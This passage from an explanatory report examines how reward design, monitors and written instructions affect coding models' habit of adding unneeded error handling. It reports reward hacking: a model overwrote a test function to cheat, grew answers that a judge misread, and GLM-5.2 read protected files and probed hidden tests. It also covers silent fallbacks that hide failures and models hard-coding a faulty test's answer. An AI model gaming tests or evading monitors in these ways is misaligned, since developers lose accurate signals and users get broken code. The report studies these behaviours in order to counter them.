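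Adding a quality score Q to the test score T is still not safe under GRPO, which compares rollouts only with others on the same task. If all eight rollouts on a hard task fail, they differ only in their quality scores, and the update favours the emptiest program. Multiplying instead, with R = T × (1 + λQ), removes this incentive because every failing program gets 0.

When all eight rollouts pass, only quality again distinguishes them, as the developer wants. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a trivial or mistaken difference in Q can have as much influence as a serious one. Cursor omits this division when training Composer 2 because, according to Schmid, it amplifies noise when all the rollouts are equally correct.

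*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and found that optimising a single automatic measure of quality invites gaming. Some models learned to write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* mentions a less obvious trick, splitting code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity measure. The same trick would lower the erosion score in SlopCodeBench, which counts only functions above a complexity threshold.

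Some combined rewards seem to have produced real improvement. Robeyns (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a quality score from an industry list of automated measures and trained one model with it and a control without it. Expert annotators who did not know which model had written the code confirmed the gain in quality, which is better evidence than a rise in the score used for training. The model trained with the score also did at least as well as the control on correctness. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combines tests with automatic detectors of security weaknesses, but the detectors rely on approximations and miss some kinds of weakness, so code that passes them may still be insecure. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) adds a score from Pylint, which checks Python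 code, without running it, for faults such as unused variables and unreachable code. This kind of checker can find a broad exception handler but can't determine whether the failure it guards against is possible.

Kadam's own experiments give a reason to discount gains on the measure a model was trained on. They compared finetuned models with best-of-n, which samples several programs from an unchanged model and keeps the one a ranker scores highest. With the same amount of compute, the finetuned models clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of issues reported by the analysers they were trained on. Of 66 varied techniques tested on one open model, one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, which is about what chance would produce. A new reward meant to reduce unneeded guards should at least beat the equivalent baseline, which is to sample eight programs and keep the passing one with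 the fewest unneeded guards.

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends tests as the main reward for fixing problems in real projects, with other signals only in support. This protects correctness, but ordinary tests rarely fail because of guards, so only the quality score discourages them.

### Correcting for length and style

If a reward adds up scores for parts of a program, a longer program can score higher just by having more parts. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) describes this problem in a reward model that scored code line by line. The coding model could raise its total by writing extra lines that each scored well. Adjusting the score for length reduced this, but the model could still gain reward from excess comments, which are easier to write than correct code. The solution was to label comments as neutral when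 training the reward model, so that they added nothing to the score.

Guards need subtler labels because some of them deserve credit. This also makes it hard to correct the reward model in the earlier example, which gave every guard a bonus of 0.85 points. A developer could subtract 0.85 points per guard from the model's score, but then raters' preferences would have no effect on how guards are scored, even in the stock function. Subtracting more would recreate the fixed penalty. To correct the model, the developer has to collect new comparisons in which raters can see whether the failure a guard handles is possible.

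Cursor also charges Composer 2 for effort. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the penalty as

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

where x combines the tokens the model writes and reads with the number of tool calls and turns, and k and q control the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the first three units of effort cost 2 points, while three more after 99 cost only 0.3. Cursor wanted the model to finish easy tasks quickly and still think at length about hard ones. Such a penalty should discourage needless guards slightly on small tasks, because they take tokens to write, but it charges the same for a needed handler of equal length. On long tasks it hardly affects either.

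### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

A developer can have a monitor flag bad rollouts instead of improving the reward for all rollouts. *Steering RL Training*, a study from the MATS research programme, compared ways to handle the flagged rollouts. It gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, LeetCode programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt named the function that would test the answer, `run_tests()`, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. A correct solution earned 3 points, and proper formatting earned 0.5.

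The model almost never tried this before training (0.09% of answers). It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it cheated in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem but wrote its own test function anyway. The study tested three remedies, with three training runs for each set-up:

- A penalty subtracted 3 points from flagged rollouts.
- Screening left flagged rollouts out of the update.
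- Inoculation prompting told the model during training to pass the tests by any means or to exploit loopholes, and dropped that instruction afterwards. The hope is that the model will connect cheating with the instruction and stop when it is gone.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected. Under screening, correct answers that also replaced the tests became more common because the monitor did not flag them. Discarding can also cause a different problem. Composer learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor discarded them.

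Imperfect monitors did worse, though not in proportion to their accuracy. When a monitor was made to err 10% of the time, penalised models still cheated in 15% of answers on average, because one of the three runs learned the hack. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, so the penalty still protected against cheating, but it also flagged so many honest answers that the models learned less programming. When the same judge was used for screening instead of a penalty, two of the three runs learned to cheat.

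Cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. There were about 15 runs of each, so that difference could be due to chance. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced programming ability by 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did.

The failed penalty run illustrates how large a penalty must be. An undetected cheat earned 3.5 points, a detected one 0.5, and an honest wrong answer also 0.5. With 90% detection, cheating was worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure. In general, if the monitor catches a share r of the cheating, the penalty P has to satisfy

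3.5 − rP < 0.5, or P > 3 ÷ r

The penalty must be more than 3.33 points at 90% detection and more than 6 points at 50%. A larger penalty also takes more points from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

Inoculation prompting gave modest and very uneven protection. In some runs the model rarely cheated after the instruction was removed, while in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that described the loophole outright protected best, but it also reduced programming ability the most.

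The calculation is different for guards because a fallback gains much less reward than a cheat. In the earlier example, it raised the pass rate by 3.5 percentage points, or 0.035 on a reward of 1. If a monitor catches half of all unneeded fallbacks, a penalty of 0.1 lowers their reward by 0.05 on average, which outweighs that gain. But if the monitor also flags 20% of the handlers a program needs, those handlers lose 0.02 on average. When no test causes the failure a needed handler is there for, the handler gains nothing to offset this loss, and training slowly removes it. With the fault-injection tests in the table, the retry gains an extra 0.25, which is easily enough for training to keep it. A penalty for unneeded guards is therefore much safer alongside tests that reward the needed ones.

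The study's results may not fully carry over to guards. Hidden tests could identify the cheating with certainty, whereas monitoring guards requires understanding the project. The study also used one small model with its reasoning switched off. Models may learn to get past a monitor, too. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, monitor accuracy dropped by about 16 points from start to finish. One model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. Another seemed to add more misleading comments, though this came from a language model's summary and the researchers called it speculative.

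A similar defence in a commercial model partly worked, according to a second-hand account in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 learned during RL to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added fixed rules and a language-model judge to filter this out, but the behaviour persisted on the unmodified SWE-Bench Pro benchmark.

Developers can also change the situations the model trains in. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Online and Offline RL* that models sometimes abandon a correct program when it fails a faulty test, for example by writing the test's wrong answer into the code. They put incorrect test results into some of the training feedback but still based the reward on the program's performance on the real tests. The models became better at keeping a correct program. The same approach might work for silent fallbacks, which are another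 way of satisfying a visible test at the expense of the program, but Chen and colleagues did not study them.

### Training models to make smaller edits

A reward for small edits doesn't need a monitor that recognises guards. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to stop over-editing, those given supervised fine-tuning overfitted to the kinds of bug in their training data. Of the methods they tried, RL gave the best balance between making small edits on unfamiliar kinds of bug and keeping the model's other abilities.

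The difference makes sense because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy particular repairs, which it can do by learning to reverse each type of planted bug. RL can instead reward any small repair that works, so it more strongly encourages the model to learn the general rule.

This is the most direct evidence that training can reduce a habit close to the one Karpathy complained about, since most of the worst over-edits contained added checks or fallbacks. But the training generalised from some artificial bugs to others, in short functions that worked before the researchers broke them. A request for a new feature has no known smallest edit to compare with. A reward for small edits can also discourage necessary code. If the reported bug is that the stock function fails whenever the network drops, the right repair adds several lines of error handling, and a model that has learned to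 change one token will attempt a smaller fix that can't work.

### What developers disclose

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has come closest to confirming the practitioners' explanation. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, October 2025) says that models trained only on automatic checks such as unit tests have no incentive to write good code, and lists "excessive try-catch blocks" as one result. For SWE-1.5, Cognition combined tests with rubrics for code quality and an agent that tries out finished features in a browser. Before training, human experts also looked for ways to fool these graders, a process Cognition calls reward hardening. Cognition reports that several rounds greatly reduced the number of bad solutions that passed.

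The post gives no experimental evidence for its claim about try/catch and doesn't report how often the model used the construct before or after training. Cognition described the training as small in scale and expected stronger effects on code quality in later models. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes Cognition's benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a change, which specifies quality in more detail. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and standards for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, which may be practical for a benchmark but hardly for a large training set.

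Cursor discloses more about its methods. It trained Composer 2 with separate rewards for coding style and communication, and with penalties for poor tool use, such as leaving to-do items unfinished. During training, Cursor saw the model start writing long stretches of reasoning in code comments and, in other cases, stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally adds rewards to deal with such behaviour. Its report doesn't give the formula for the style reward or mention error handling.

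Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method. A single reward for a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens is a weak signal about one bad line, so Cursor picks the message where the model went wrong and inserts a short hint there. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to what it might write next. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that message only. Cursor's example is a call to a tool that doesn't exist, where the hint lists the available tools. Cursor also applied the method to coding style, but published no results for that.

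This could work well for guards. Where the model wraps the price lookup in a try/except, the hint could be that the website only offers sizes in the table. The result would depend largely on whether the model could have found that fact in the project. If it could, training teaches it to use what it has read, but if the fact appears only in the hint, training teaches it to leave out guards without a reason.

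According to Schmid, Kimi K2.5's developers paired automatic checks with language-model graders for open-ended qualities such as helpfulness. They also wanted the model to split work among several agents, so they at first rewarded it for creating them. This risked teaching it to create agents with no useful work to do. They added a reward for completed subtasks, then gradually reduced both bonuses to zero, so that only success at the task counted by the end. Temporary bonuses work when the desired behaviour helps the model succeed. Leaving out a needless guard rarely changes a test result, so a reward for leaving it out probably has to be permanent.

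Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) is the most explicit about penalties. Cosine trained its Lumen Outpost model with penalties for unnecessary branching, duplicated logic, dead code and departures from the project's conventions, and with rewards for small changes that reuse existing code. It reports that the model scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. That is a relative gain of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The post doesn't report whether independent reviewers preferred the code. The branching penalty should discourage needless guards, but it could also discourage necessary ones, since both add branches.

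### Correcting too far

A reward that removes guards may remove too many. The invented rates below show how a developer could miss this. They are the shares of runs in which a model adds a guard, on tasks where the failure it guards against is impossible and on tasks where it can happen.

| Model | Failure impossible | Failure possible | Evidence responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40% | 80% | 50% |
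| After a fixed penalty | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| After a reward that uses context | 5% | 75% | 93% |

A benchmark that counts only unneeded guards would give the two retrained models the same score. Evidence responsiveness, ParanoiaEval's measure of how much the deciding fact matters, doesn't show the loss either, because the fixed penalty cut both rates by the same proportion. The developer has to look at the two rates separately to see the loss.

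Even then, a lower rate in the third column isn't always a fault, because a guard in ParanoiaEval's tasks may be defensible but not required. For tasks where the failure is possible, a developer could decide how the program should handle it and add a test that triggers it. A model that had merely stopped writing try/except would fail those tests.

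## Written instructions as a correction after training

A developer who can't retrain a model can give it written instructions to leave out unnecessary guards. These can go in the user's request or in the system prompt, which the product's maker places before every conversation. They can also go in a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The instructions don't change the model, so the habit can return when they're missing.

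According to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, Codex collects such files from the user's settings folder and from every folder between the top of the project and the one where the agent is working. It inserts each file as a separate message before the user's request, and files from deeper folders override earlier ones. The shop could therefore forbid new error handlers in general but ask for one retry in the folder with the warehouse code. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these files closely.

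### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

In the "Overeagerness" section of *Prompting best practices*, as it appeared online on 21 October 2026, Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic's suggested prompt to counter this includes instructions not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation for "scenarios that can't happen", to trust internal code, and to validate only what comes from outside, such as user input.

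OpenAI's guide, as of 3 June 2026, recommends a starter prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under "Tight error handling", the prompt forbids broad try/catch blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible. OpenAI's API documentation had the same wording on 5 September 2026.

The table applies a literal reading of both texts to the shop's two functions.

| Version | Anthropic's wording | OpenAI's wording |
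|---|---|---|
| Stock, no handling | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stock, one retry | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stock, returns 0 after any failure | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden |
| Price, catches the error and returns 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Price, catches the error and raises a clearer one | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Price, `PRICES.get(size, 0)` | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Anthropic's wording depends on whether a failure can happen. A connection can be lost, so the wording doesn't clearly rule out the stock function that returns made-up zeros. OpenAI's wording depends on what the code does after a failure, so it rules out that function but allows an unnecessary handler that reports the error accurately. A developer who wants to prevent both faults needs both rules. Both texts also cover the price function that uses `get`, which a penalty on try/except blocks would miss.

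OpenAI's prompt tells the model not to return early on invalid input without logging or notification. A model might take this as permission to log a warning and return 0, although the prompt's ban on success-shaped fallbacks suggests it shouldn't. If it did, the website would still show the product as sold out, and staff would find out only if they read the log.

Instructions can also conflict. Another sample prompt in Anthropic's guide is meant to stop Claude from writing code that only satisfies the tests. It asks for a solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable", while the prompt against overengineering forbids designing for hypothetical future requirements. A developer who copies both gives the model a reason to add some of the code that the second forbids.

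### Whether instructions reduce the habit

Neither guide reports how often a model adds needless guards with and without the recommended text. OpenAI started from the default prompt for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and tuned it on internal evaluations. OpenAI lists correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and bias for action as the targets, but not error handling. Anthropic advises developers to assume that any technique described for a named model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

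The closest controlled comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose request to preserve the original code cut the average amount of superfluous change by about a third. That measure includes every kind of superfluous change, so the number of guards may have fallen by more or less than a third. Orlanski and colleagues' list of bad habits also improved GPT-5.5's code but made it somewhat less correct.

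ParanoiaEval gives some evidence about the effect of stating facts rather than giving orders. In 111 of its 200 pairs, the deciding fact is one sentence in the user's request. In the tasks where the user had accepted a risk or settled a decision, the sentence reduced the average rate of unneeded protection from 54.0% to 19.3%.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a request to correct a web address for a service in China. When the user added "I will add the tests myself", GPT-5.6 Luna changed one file and ran the existing tests. Without that sentence, it also wrote a new test. In another example, a user told GPT-5.6 Terra that it only needed to run one test file, and it reported 69 passing tests after 10 seconds. Without that information, it ran a much larger set of tests, some of which needed software that wasn't installed, and gave a less useful answer, reporting 86 errors after 45 seconds.

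A developer might therefore get better results by writing "every caller already validates the product's name" than by banning needless checks in general. ParanoiaEval can't confirm this, because its tasks whose relevant facts are mostly in the project's files also involve other kinds of protection.

Luo and colleagues removed the projects' instruction files so that the agents got no extra guidance, but they did not report the default prompts of Claude Code and Codex. If Codex's prompt included the rule on error handling, GPT-5.5 still added unneeded protection in 42.7% of avoidance runs. If it didn't, the benchmark did not test the rule. Running the same tasks with and without the rule would show whether it works.

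### When agents ignore project rules

A January 2026 post from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes coding agents that ignore written rules. The author used the agent Cline with a Claude Sonnet model and tried a published set of rules and a "memory bank" of files about the project. The agent could still overengineer, add documentation the author never used, or wrap everything in try/catch instead of fixing the bug. The author blames the lack of enforcement, since the files only add text, and also finds that the rules start to conflict as the files grow. The post describes one person's experience and gives no counts.

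In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents complied with instruction files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a short program to check each one. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions they could evaluate, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and ones they never followed.

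Part of that split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and 26.3% had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. The average also doesn't measure the instructions' effect, because agents would have done some of these things without being told.

The study is also poorly suited to evaluating rules about error handling. Its checking programs received whole files from before and after each commit, without a list of the changed lines, so a check for broad catches could attribute an existing one to the agent. Voria and colleagues kept only instructions that a fairly simple program could verify from the files. A ban on broad catches might qualify, but a ban on guards against impossible failures probably wouldn't, since a simple program can't determine which failures are possible.

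The wording of a rule also affects whether agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the end of the instruction files for 86 tasks. It required the agent to put a marker comment below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They wrote four versions of the rule: a direct order, an order with a reason, a condition beginning with "if", and a prohibition beginning with "never". The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment.

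| Model | Order | Order with reason | "If" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

These percentages understate how often agents followed the rule for a single function. If an agent adds the required comment 95% of the time and changes five functions, it gets all five right in about 77% of sessions (0.95⁵), assuming its lapses are independent. The two open models did badly with every wording, but the researchers ran them in only one tool, so the tool may partly explain their results.

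The poor result for "never" on Sonnet 5 may not carry over to the companies' texts, although these consist largely of prohibitions. The tested rule banned functions without the comment, so agents had to add something to follow it. They can obey a ban on broad catches by leaving something out, which may be easier. The "if" result is more relevant. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. Under Anthropic's rule, agents must judge each time whether a failure can happen, so they may follow it less reliably than a flat ban on broad catches. However, each style was tested with only one wording, so the differences may come from the particular sentences.

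The experiment partly supports Anthropic's advice on writing prompts. Anthropic recommends saying what the model should do instead of what it shouldn't, which fits the results for Sonnet 5. It also recommends explaining the reason for a rule, but giving a reason made no difference on Opus 5 and lowered compliance on Sonnet 5.

Long instruction files may not be the main problem. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by McMillan in which the length of the file, its structure, the rule's position and the presence of conflicting rules did not change compliance. This counts against part of DAPLab's explanation. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code guide that performance degrades as the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) fills up. Both may be true, because in a long session most of the text in the window comes from the conversation, the files the agent has read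 and the output of its commands, rather than the instruction file.

Rules that stop the agent from finishing its task may be the hardest to enforce. Tsuchida and colleagues also cite a study of projects' rules about AI contributions, in which four models never obeyed rules requiring them to refuse to contribute, even when the prompt contained the exact text. A rule against silent fallbacks can also conflict with finishing the task, though less severely. If the agent can't get the warehouse request to work, obeying the rule means handing over a program that visibly fails.

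Instruction files also raised the cost of a task by about 20% in an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, cited by Voria and colleagues. Files written by developers slightly improved the agents' success rate, while files written by language models slightly lowered it.

### Asking the model to review its changes

Some developers write more detailed rules, telling the agent to let errors reach the caller, to rely on data that the program guarantees, and never to invent a value after a failure. They also advise having the model reread its changes once the code is written and replace any placeholder values returned after a failure with descriptive errors. They reason that a model may lose track of a rule while writing a large change but still recognise a violation when that is all it has to look for. In the stock function, it would have to find a single line, `return 0`.

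This advice comes from practice, and its supporters offer no measurements. Anthropic similarly advises asking the model to check its answer against stated criteria before finishing, and says this reliably catches errors, especially in code and maths. It makes an exception for Opus 5, which already checks its own work. Instructions carried over from older models can make Opus 5 check too much, so Anthropic recommends removing them. Asking the model only to search for placeholder values might avoid that problem, but a general request to double-check could replace needless guards with excessive testing.

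The review also has to distinguish correct defaults from incorrect ones. A model told to replace every default value with an error would break the game that starts with a high score of 0.

DAPLab's author goes further and has the agent write its plan in a separate file, then test and tick off each step before starting the next. The agent also looks up the rules relevant to each request and puts them at the top of the prompt. These measures still depend on the model following written instructions. An automatic check that rejects any change containing a broad catch would avoid that dependence, but it would need to exempt the program's top-level exception handler.

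### What the instructions reveal about training

A published instruction is good evidence that a company knows about a habit. Anthropic also says outright in its guide that two of its models overengineer. It mentions files, abstractions and flexibility when describing the problem, but error handling only in the suggested remedy. OpenAI, by contrast, gives a rule without saying that its model breaks it, so the rule may be a precaution or may date from the earlier model's prompt.

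Neither text explains why models overuse error handling. The same instruction would be useful whether a model had learned this habit from public code, human raters or tests that reward hiding failures.

The instructions also don't show whether either company changed its rewards. In October 2026, Anthropic's section on overeagerness still named only Opus 4.5 and 4.6, although the guide also covered Opus 5 and 5.5. Better training could explain the newer models' omission, but Anthropic may have moved its advice, since its separate guide to Opus 5 covers "task scope and over-verification". Opus 5 had the highest violation rate of the eight models in ParanoiaEval, so its absence from the section is not a sign that Anthropic had fixed the problem.
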